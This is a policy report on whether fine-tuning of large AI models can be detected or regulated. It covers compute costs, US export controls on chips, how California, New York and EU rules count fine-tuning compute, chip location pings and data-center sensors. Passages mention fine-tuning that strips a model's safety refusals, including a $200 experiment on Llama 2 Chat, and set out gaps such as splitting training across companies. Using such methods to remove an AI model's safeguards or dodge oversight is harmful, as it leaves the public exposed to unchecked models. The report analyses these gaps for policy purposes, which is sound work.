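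Reinforcement learning on a model as large as K3 still takes data-center hardware. LMSYS trained a LoRA add-on on 64 Nvidia GB300 chips, each with 277 GiB of usable memory. The chips could not hold both copies of the model at peak memory use, because the 4-bit copy that generated answers needed about 225 GiB per chip and the 16-bit copy used for training needed about 155 GiB. The two copies therefore ran in turn, each releasing part of its memory while the other ran.

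The run lasted 12 hours and had 60 steps, each with 64 answers of at most 4,096 tokens, for a total of at most 16 million tokens. Since K3 uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each token, the run probably took around 10^19 FLOP, about a quarter as much as the server run. A monitor who looked only at FLOP would consider this a tiny run, but it took 64 of the most advanced chips available because the model is so large.

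K3's score on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 13 to 23. The gain may partly come from learning to write shorter answers, because the test cut off every answer at 4,096 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong. A model of K3's strength would normally solve more than 13 of these problems with a higher limit.

### What LoRA gives up

Most of these savings depend on LoRA, so its quality matters. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, but only if the add-ons cover the layers that contain most of the parameters, which in a mixture-of-experts model are the experts. Training add-ons for the attention layers alone gave clearly worse results, even with a higher rank to make up for the missing parameters. KVCache-AI describes putting its add-ons in the attention layers, which stay on the graphics cards. If so, the gaming-card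 method probably loses some of the quality that LoRA could deliver on better hardware.

Thinking Machines also found that using a large batch of examples for each update hurts LoRA's performance more than full fine-tuning's. This is a minor problem for small teams because they rarely have the memory for large batches, and both methods did best with smaller ones.

Baseten (2025), a company that sells model hosting, tested the storage limit on a clinical note-taking task with up to 30,000 examples of about 6,000 tokens each, or about 180 million tokens in total. Add-ons of rank 8 or higher did as well as full fine-tuning at every dataset size, while ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind at 30,000 examples. This is one task and Baseten has a commercial interest, but the dataset is nearly twice the size of the server run's, and rank 16 is well above the ranks that fell behind.

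LoRA and full fine-tuning can produce different models even when their scores are equal. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights that each method produces and found very different structure. The models might therefore differ in ways that a test of the trained task would miss, such as how much of their other knowledge survives. This may not matter to someone who wants a model to do one thing.

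### Are export-controlled chips necessary?

US export rules list advanced AI chips under entry 3A090, and computers and circuit boards containing them under 4A090. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the text of 3A090. The strictest part, 3A090.a, covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, equivalent to 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" (TPP divided by chip area in square millimeters) of at least 5.92. A second part, 3A090.b, covers somewhat slower or less dense chips. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers are exempt from both parts if their TPP is below 4,800, and an exempt chip doesn't bring the computer containing it under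 4A090.

None of these limits refers to the amount of memory. National Law Review gives the H100 and the H200 the same TPP of 15,832, although the H200 has 141 GB of memory and the H100 has 80. Other parts of the rules do cover memory, but they limit its bandwidth, the speed at which data moves in and out. Paragraph 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that manufacturers place beside AI processors, if its bandwidth per square millimeter exceeds a limit. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) reports that, according to the government, every such stack in production exceeds it. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed its licensing policy on exports to China of chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB a second, again with no limit on capacity.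 Offloading relies on ordinary memory, which is far too slow to come under 3A090.c, so the entry does not cover the terabyte of it in KVCache-AI's machine.

The table compares hardware with these limits. The TPP figures for the H100, H200 and B300 come from National Law Review, and the other figures are approximate, calculated from the manufacturers' peak speeds.

| Hardware | Memory | TPP | Meets the limits of 3A090? |
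|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 (data center) | 288 GB | 54,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 (data center) | 141 GB | 15,832 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 (data center) | 80 GB | 15,832 | Yes |
| Huawei Ascend 910C (data center) | 128 GB | 12,800 | Yes, but made in China |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 (consumer) | 32 GB | 6,700 | Yes |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 (consumer) | 24 GB | 5,300 | Yes |
| Nvidia RTX 3090 (consumer) | 24 GB | 2,300 | No |
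| Nvidia DGX Spark (workstation) | 128 GB | 2,000 | No |
| Nvidia L4 (data center) | 24 GB | 1,900 | Yes, because of its density |
| Apple Mac Studio, M3 Ultra | up to 512 GB | 900 | No |

The RTX 3090 is faster than the L4 and has the same amount of memory, but only the L4 is controlled, because Nvidia sells it for data centers. The DGX Spark and the Mac Studio use unified memory, which the CPU and the graphics processor share. Unified memory is slower than the memory on a graphics card but much cheaper per gigabyte, so a desktop machine with an eighth of an H100's TPP can have more memory than the H100.

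The rules for chips listed in 3A090 restrict exports, mainly to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Holland & Knight (2026) note that they also apply to companies elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those countries. Someone in the United States can buy an H100 or an RTX 4090 without a license. The entry also provides license exceptions for consumer cards above the limit. Whether controlled chips are necessary therefore matters most for users in embargoed countries and for any scheme that would track only the listed chips.

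An RTX 3090, a graphics card from 2020, is enough for the desktop run. It can hold an 8-billion-parameter model in memory, even at 16 bits per parameter, and would finish in about three hours at 30 percent of its peak speed.

The server run is slower without controlled chips but still practical. Four RTX 3090s together have 96 GB of memory, enough for a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, and could process the 100 million tokens in about three days. A single DGX Spark could also hold the model but would need about two weeks. Both estimates assume 30 percent of peak performance, which home-built machines may not reach.

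Controlled chips make the cluster run much more practical. A hundred RTX 3090s have enough speed to finish it in about 16 days and enough memory to hold the model at 4 bits, but in practice they would take much longer because consumer cards lack the fast links that data-center chips use to exchange data. Someone would also have to build and maintain the machines. Renting the 256 H100s is easier for anyone who can, and their combined TPP of about 4 million is a third of the threshold in the new remote-access rule.

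A Chinese team could also use domestic chips such as Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has more memory than an H100 and about 80 percent of its TPP. US export rules can't stop Huawei from selling the chip in China, but they make it harder to produce by restricting memory and manufacturing equipment. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned companies that using Ascend chips could breach its rules. Software for adapting models on these chips is less mature than Nvidia's but is catching up. KTransformers, the project behind the gaming-card test, has added initial support for Ascend.

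## How do AI laws count the compute spent on fine-tuning?

Export rules depend on chip speed, while the main AI safety laws depend on how much compute went into a model. None of the three example runs comes near a legal threshold on its own, but each starts from a model that someone else trained with a great deal of compute. A run could therefore reach a threshold if the law also counts that earlier compute.

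Suppose one company uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and publishes it, and another uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train it further. California and New York add the two amounts, which gives 1.1 × 10^26. The EU divides the new compute by the original, which gives 22 percent, and imposes duties above a set percentage. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have counted only the new compute, 2 × 10^25, and set a separate threshold for it.

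### Adding the runs together

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law concerns catastrophic risk, such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of at least 50 people, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

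Adding fine-tuning compute to the compute of the original training run prevents a developer from stopping just below 10^26 operations and calling the rest fine-tuning. The sum also exceeds the threshold when someone downloads a model already above 10^26 and trains it briefly. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power the person has used or intends to use, so the downloader should not become one. The heaviest duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

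New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that the first version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute, and models distilled from them using more than $5 million of compute. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed the distillation clause and the $100 million condition and brought the definition into line with California's.

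At the on-demand price of $4.50 an hour for an H100, $5 million buys about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The distillation clause could therefore have covered a student model trained with about a hundredth of the compute New York now requires. It would still have missed the cluster run, which costs about $25,000.

The federal government has abandoned two measures. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 also set its threshold at 10^26 operations, but Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that it did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted exports of the weights of the most compute-intensive closed models, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

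### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Providers must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, they must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

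The EU AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

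Modifiers who don't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it use a fallback threshold. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens estimates training compute. The modifier and the original developer train the same model, so the number of parameters cancels out and the comparison depends only on token counts. Someone who adapts a model that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens would have to use more than 5 trillion to become a provider. The 126 million tokens of public US military doctrine are about one forty-thousandth of that 5 trillion.

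A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification and the new data, and the copyright policy has to cover only that data. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties for models with systemic risk.

The one-third test applies only to outsiders who modify a model. The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its main pre-training run, so any further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, counts toward the 10^25 threshold. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the final guidelines make this difference explicit. For fine-tuning through a provider's API, the Commission suggests that control over the weights may help determine who counts as the modifier.

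According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the original provider seems to remain responsible for a model modified with compute below the one-third threshold, unless the modifier releases it under its own name or trademark. That exception could matter a good deal, since people who publish fine-tuned models often rename them. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically above one third. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

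There is no clear sign that the European Commission changed the rule in 2026. In May 2026, the download page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) listed only the July 2025 version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines both April 28 and July 18, 2026, but it describes the same 10^23 criterion and mentions no change to the treatment of modifiers. The second date is exactly a year after the original publication and may be a mistake.

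### What goes into the EU count

An annex to the guidelines lists the compute developers should count. For a model without systemic risk, they count only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. To check whether a model crosses 10^25 FLOP, they count more broadly, including the compute used to generate synthetic training data that isn't public. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

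The EU is a partial exception to Ansari's point that compute thresholds ignore inference. In distillation, the compute a teacher model uses to generate training data for a student can count toward the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold if the data stays private. The student's developer may have trouble estimating that compute because companies that sell access to a model seldom disclose its size. The compute used to train the teacher doesn't count.

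Developers can also leave out of their count any recomputation done to save memory, which adds about a third to the compute a run uses. The annex lets them estimate compute either from the formula or from the number of chips, their peak speed, their average utilization and the running time. The second method includes recomputation, so a developer who doesn't subtract it could report about a third more compute than one who uses the formula for an identical run.

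Another exclusion covers compute that helps only through what people learn from it. The count for EdgeRunner's 40 or more fine-tuning runs would probably include mainly the final run, since the team discarded most of the others. If six successive cluster runs each continue from the weights the previous one produced, all six would count, because they all contribute to the final model.

### The example runs under each rule

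Applying the rules to the example runs requires assuming how many tokens the base models were trained on. The language models in the Commission's annex used between 3.3 trillion and 36 trillion training tokens, so 15 trillion is a reasonable figure. With that many tokens, training would have taken about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for the desktop run's 8-billion-parameter model, 6 × 10^24 for the server run's model and 4.5 × 10^24 for the cluster run's model, which has 50 billion active parameters.

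Each number in the table is the threshold divided by the compute that counts under the rule. A number below 1 means a duty would apply.

| Rule | Threshold | Desktop run | Server run | Cluster run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York: original plus new compute | 10^26 | 140 | 16 | 22 |
| EU, original provider: original plus new compute | 10^25 | 14 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| EU, modifier who knows the original compute | One third of original | 500,000 | 50,000 | 250 |
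| EU, modifier who doesn't, ordinary model | 3.3 × 10^22 | 69,000 | 790 | 5.6 |
| EU, modifier who doesn't, systemic-risk model | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.9 million | 79,000 | 560 |
| California's vetoed SB 1047: new compute only | 3 × 10^25 | 63 million | 710,000 | 5,000 |
| Pistillo and Villalobos' proposal | 15% of original | 225,000 | 22,500 | 110 |

No run triggers a duty under any rule. The first two rows come closest, but almost all of that compute comes from the base models. The cluster run adds 0.13 percent to its model's total and the other two runs add far less, so those rows would look the same without any fine-tuning.

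The cluster run comes within a factor of six of the threshold for an ordinary model whose original compute is unknown. A team that can estimate the original compute gets a threshold about 45 times higher, so it has good reason to make the estimate. The annex gives its formula only for dense models, so the team would also have to know to count only the active parameters. Counting all 1 trillion would wrongly put the run above the lower threshold.

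### Training in installments

Pistillo and Villalobos describe a loophole in compute thresholds. A developer trains a model to just below the threshold, then continues training it on general-purpose data and calls the extra training fine-tuning. If the law doesn't count fine-tuning compute, the developer avoids the duties that apply above the threshold, even though the model is as capable as one that exceeds it.

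California's and the EU's rules close this loophole for a developer acting alone, but the EU's rule leaves a gap when one company modifies another's model. Suppose company A publishes a model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and company B adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total of 1.05 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold for systemic risk. If A had done the extra training, it would have had to notify the Commission within two weeks. But B added 31 percent of A's compute, which is below the one-third threshold for becoming a provider. Company C could then add another 30 percent, and the guidelines have no rule for adding up successive modifications by different companies.

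Under a relative threshold, people can also use a lot of compute to modify the largest models without reaching the threshold. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a third is 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the amount that creates a presumption of systemic risk when a developer trains a model from scratch. The threshold is much easier to reach for a small model. One of the annex's examples has 1.54 billion parameters and took about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP to train. A third of that would cost about $230,000 at on-demand prices, which a company adapting the model to a new language might plausibly spend.

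SB 1047 would have avoided that problem with a fixed threshold. According to a California Assembly analysis, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would have become a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The final bill also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the fine-tuning rule seems to have applied only if the starting model was already above 10^26 operations. A developer could have started with a model trained on 9 × 10^25 operations, doubled the compute through fine-tuning and stayed outside the bill.

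One proposal is to count fine-tuning toward the threshold once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, whether in one run or several. The percentage is based on a 2022 study of how language models improve with more training, known as the Chinchilla paper. In that study, the model's prediction error, or loss, falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15. The measurements vary by about 1 percent, so an improvement has to reach about 2 percent to be distinguishable from noise. Reducing the loss by 2 percent takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the compute, an increase of 14.4 percent, rounded up to 15.

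This would catch company B, since its 31 percent would count and bring the total above 10^25. It would catch a chain of companies only if each knew how much compute its predecessors had used, so someone would have to keep a record as the model changed hands. The derivation also concerns general text prediction, where gains are slow. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a training method that greatly improved performance on some tasks using 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute. The cluster run falls within that range, far below their 15 percent.

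For distillation, they suggest that regulators allow for compute savings of up to about tenfold when applying a threshold. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP could then cover a student model trained with 10^25 FLOP. With the same tenfold adjustment, the cluster run would still count as only 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

These gaps matter more for large companies than for small teams. Company B's extra training would cost more than $10 million at on-demand prices. Bringing A's model up to 10^25 FLOP would take more than 300 cluster runs or nearly 48,000 server runs, each building on the last. Better rules for adding up compute would make it harder to disguise a large training run as fine-tuning, but they would not bring small runs any closer to triggering a legal duty.

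### The case for leaving small modifiers alone

Many regulators and researchers think most people who fine-tune a model should not have to file documents about it. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning usually uses less than 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training, and that at the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Llama. If the creator of every model had to file documents, regulators would have a huge number to read and little reason to expect that they concerned anything dangerous. The European Commission also wants developers to be able to build on existing models without excessive burdens.

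Lowering the threshold far enough to include both a hospital and a criminal removing a model's refusals would also put most of the burden on the hospital. The hospital would probably file the required documents, and the criminal probably would not.

However, compute is a poor guide to how much a modification changes the risk, as the $200 experiment on Llama 2 Chat showed. The Commission's underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indication, so officials could in principle decide that a tiny modification of a very capable model meets the test. But the guidelines justify the duties above one third partly on the ground that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This implies that providers of systemic-risk models should foresee what smaller modifications can do,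 including removing refusals, and take that into account before publishing the weights.

Placing the responsibility there seems better, since one company can test how easily its safeguards can be removed before thousands of people have copies of the model. But this does not address models that are already public or that fall below the systemic-risk threshold.

### Developers do their own counting

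All of these rules rely on developers to work out whether they apply. In the EU, a developer should estimate its compute before the main training run, keep track of it afterward and notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross 10^25. The Commission accepts any estimation method that, in the developer's best judgment, is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer who honestly reports 8 × 10^24 may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

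The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can demand information and evaluate models. Since August 2, 2026, it can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These powers give companies a reason to count compute honestly, and the office can ask for the records behind a figure that looks wrong.

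But the office has to know whom to ask, and it may never have heard of a modifier who passes the one-third mark without reporting it. Companies that build on a model can lodge complaints, and some modifiers publish the size of their training runs. Otherwise, evidence of an unreported run would have to come from the chips, the data center or the company that rented out the machines.

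## What does knowing a chip's location reveal about its work?

Nvidia already tracks the location of some chips, and Congress may soon require location tracking. Supporters of this tracking mainly want to stop people from smuggling advanced chips into China. Location is much less useful for detecting adaptation runs, because most of these runs can use chips that are where they should be.

### How a chip proves where it is

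Most proposals use a "ping". A landmark server, a computer in a place the inspectors know, sends the chip a random message. The chip signs the message with a secret key stored on the chip and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the owner can't reuse an old reply because the message is different every time.

The server also measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travels at most 2,000 km in total, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away. It is usually much closer, because cable routes are indirect and the equipment along the way adds delays. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer.

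For example, if a chip in southern Malaysia replies to a server in Singapore in 3 milliseconds, it must be within 300 km of the server. China's southernmost province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds over fiber. If a smuggler used a radio link, whose signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, the reply would still take about 13 milliseconds. Pings from several landmarks narrow the area further, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

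The timing method places a chip within a region rather than at an address. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested it on a rented machine, using 11 other data-center sites around the world as decoys. The timings ruled out nine decoys but were consistent with both the true site and the other two. One of the 169 reference points gave an impossibly short time because its registered location was wrong, so inspectors also need to be sure where their reference points are.

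Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access and laboratory equipment might extract the chip's secret key. A decoy holding the key could then answer from Malaysia while the real chip worked in China. They propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes the processing units inside a GPU compete to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs from chip to chip. In a test on 24 Nvidia H200s, this identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time from one run, and every time from the better of two runs.

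Each run took about 2.9 seconds, though, much longer than the signal's travel time. If the program's running time varied by 1 percent, the 29-millisecond difference could hide a move of 2,900 km. The manufacturer would also have to record each chip's fingerprints before selling it.

### Pings, inspections and paperwork

Estimates of the cost of pings have become less optimistic. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" in *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026). CSET still prefers pings to the alternatives, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, because sending inspectors everywhere would cost more as the number of chips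 grows. It also argues that the debate has given too little attention to the shortcomings of pings.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates methods that governments or companies could introduce within about a year. The table gives some of these ratings, along with the most obvious way to cheat each method.

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | How an owner could cheat |
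|---|---|---|---|
| Pings | High | Low | Extract the key and leave a decoy |
| On-site inspections | High | High | Set up fake equipment |
| Remote video inspections | Medium | Fairly high, during setup | Fake the video |
| Checks of export documents | Low | Low | Forge documents or hide who owns a company |

The high rating for pings is partly a prediction, since export officials don't use them yet, and it comes from a paper that IAPS first published. On-site inspections have a longer record, which includes alleged attempts to deceive inspectors. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly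 posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

The cheapest alternative is a company attestation, in which the owner declares that the chips are where they should be. This costs almost nothing, but the government has to trust the owner, who has the most reason to lie.

All of these methods work best with a chip registry that lists each chip's authorized location. A ping can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but the registry is needed to check whether it is allowed there. CSET recommends that a single organization track where every chip belongs, even after several resales. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the export rules, does not yet track chips this closely. According to Avellar and Grunewald, its records show how many chips companies have shipped over time but not how many a site has now.

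### Tracking in practice, December 2026

Nvidia announced its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Data-center operators install a program on their servers that reports which chips are there, where they are and how they are performing. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the program supports Nvidia's data-center chips from the H100's generation onward and sends its readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Its cryptographic check that a chip is genuine works only on the two newest generations, which don't include the H100. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, notes that the tool can't disable a chip and that smugglers could decline to install it.

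Nvidia has since pressed companies to use it. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies there had to enroll to become official Nvidia partners. On November 30, Nvidia extended the requirement to certain "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in AI) outside the United States. They must use the tool to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery, but it hasn't given a timetable or announced penalties. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a number that a single very large data center can hold.

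Congress is considering a broader legal requirement, the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to help show whether the chip had been diverted. Pings are one option, but the department could accept periodic on-site audits instead. Rehman, who has no legal training, rightly notes that "periodic" audits may be predictable, which would let owners prepare for them.

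The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm the story. But Nvidia already sells a tool that reports where its chips are, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

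Nvidia also objects to backdoors and kill switches. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, argues that the bill's text cannot be read to require a kill switch or geofencing (stopping a chip from working outside a permitted area).

Support for the bill grew in November, after reports about Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company under investigation for suspected smuggling. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers want to add parts of the Chip Security Act and other chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head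 of an advocacy group estimates up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the measures will pass.

On December 3, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion. Congress was still considering the bills after the hearing.

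### What a location report would show of the three runs

A successful ping shows which chip replied and roughly where it is. Combined with a registry, pings can also show that a chip is somewhere it shouldn't be or has stopped replying. They don't show what the chip is computing, which model or data it is using, or who is giving it instructions. The chip signs the same kind of message whether it is idle, running a chatbot or removing a model's refusals. Fleet Intelligence's readings of power and chip use might reveal more about the work, but they are separate from the location check.

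A chip's user can also be in a different country from the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. In his opening statement, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott raised the issue of Chinese developers renting chips in Southeast Asia (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips could pass every location check.

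The server run would look the same as any other rental in location data. The eight H100s stay in the cloud company's data center, while the customer may be thousands of kilometers away. If the company pinged its chips once a day, it would get the same eight serial numbers from the same place before and after the five-hour run. The cluster run would likewise produce 256 ordinary replies.

The desktop run uses a gaming card at home. The RTX 4090 is fast enough to be on the export-control list, and the Chip Security Act, as introduced, covered the chips on that list, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. But the Act would require tracking mechanisms only for exports and transfers abroad, so a card sold in an American shop would not need one. Fleet Intelligence doesn't support the RTX 4090 either. Even if every such card answered pings, the replies would only show that the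 cards were in people's homes, where gaming cards are usually kept. The RTX 3090, which could also do the run, is not on the control list.

Chips sold earlier are another gap. As written, the March text would not require a mechanism on an H100 that a Malaysian company bought in 2023 and still uses, although it might if the company sold the chip. The owner could install Fleet Intelligence voluntarily. Scher and Thiergart discuss a stronger option, a tamper-proof enclosure around the chip and a secure processor that answers the pings. They estimate that this would take one to two years to develop and about another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. Fitting it would require access to those chips.

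Nvidia's system doesn't cover other companies' chips. The Chip Security Act could extend to other American chips, such as AMD's, but the United States can't make Huawei report where its Ascend chips are in China. A Chinese team could do the cluster run on Ascend chips without affecting any American location record.

### Licenses to operate a chip

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate advanced GPUs. According to Infobae, each chip would have to verify its license before it could connect, whereas the Chip Security Act would only show where chips are and could not disable a diverted one. Under a license system, a smuggled chip might not work at all.

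Such a license check would work much like the kill switch that Nvidia opposes and the current bill avoids. It would also do little about adaptation runs on licensed chips. A cloud company with a valid license could still rent out its servers, and customers could fine-tune any model on them. Congress could make the license conditional on the operator checking its customers, but the useful information would then come from the operator, not the chip.

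It isn't clear from Foster's published remarks whether the proposal covers gaming cards. If it did, it would matter more for the desktop run. Millions of people would then need a license to play video games, and the license would still permit fine-tuning.

### What a count of missing chips adds

Location data is most useful for finding chips that are not where their owners say they are. For example, Epoch AI, a research organization, cites Bloomberg reporting that suggests Megaspeed's Malaysian data centers hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company imported from Nvidia. Huang said in November that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one". The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he said at the December hearing that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after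 some inspections were blocked. He also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Checking regular pings against a registry could help settle such a dispute without relying on either company's count.

A gap of that size would matter for adaptation as well as for large training runs. If 20,000 H100s were missing, whoever had them could do 78 cluster runs at once. Investigators who found the chips would know which companies to question, but not whether anyone had done those runs.

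Small gaps are much harder to find. Suppose a site declares 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers, and inspectors check servers at random. If 125 servers are missing, checking about 30 gives a 95 percent chance of finding a gap. If only one is missing, they need to check 1,188 for the same chance. That one server could repeat the server run about 1,800 times in a year.

Pings can check every chip, but chips also stop replying for ordinary reasons, such as repairs or a disconnected network cable. If 1 percent of the site's chips were out of service on a typical day, 100 chips would not reply, and eight stolen ones would not stand out until they had been offline for longer than a normal repair takes. Someone could finish the server run many times before then.

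## Can sensors in a data center recognize a fine-tuning run?

Training makes a chip draw power in a recognizable pattern, which a sensor close to the chip can usually detect, even for a small run. The pattern is much harder to detect from farther away. It also shows only that training is happening, not what the training is for.

### From outside the building

A large AI data center draws hundreds of megawatts. At 300 megawatts, the server run's 10 kilowatts are 1/30,000 of the total, and the cluster run's 320 kilowatts are about 1/1,000.

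Satellite photographs can show the size of a data center, its cooling units and the substation that feeds it, which help analysts estimate how much power the site could use. None of these change when someone starts a job on servers already inside. The heat does change, but far too little to detect from orbit. The thermal sensors on the Landsat satellites, for example, measure heat in squares about 100 meters across. Over one square, a 10-kilowatt server gives off 1 watt per square meter, while the midday sun delivers up to about 1,000. Infrared images can help show that a large data center is running, because a 300-megawatt site covering 20 hectares gives off about 1,500 watts per square meter. A sharper camera wouldn't single out one server, because its heat leaves through the same cooling equipment as its neighbors'.

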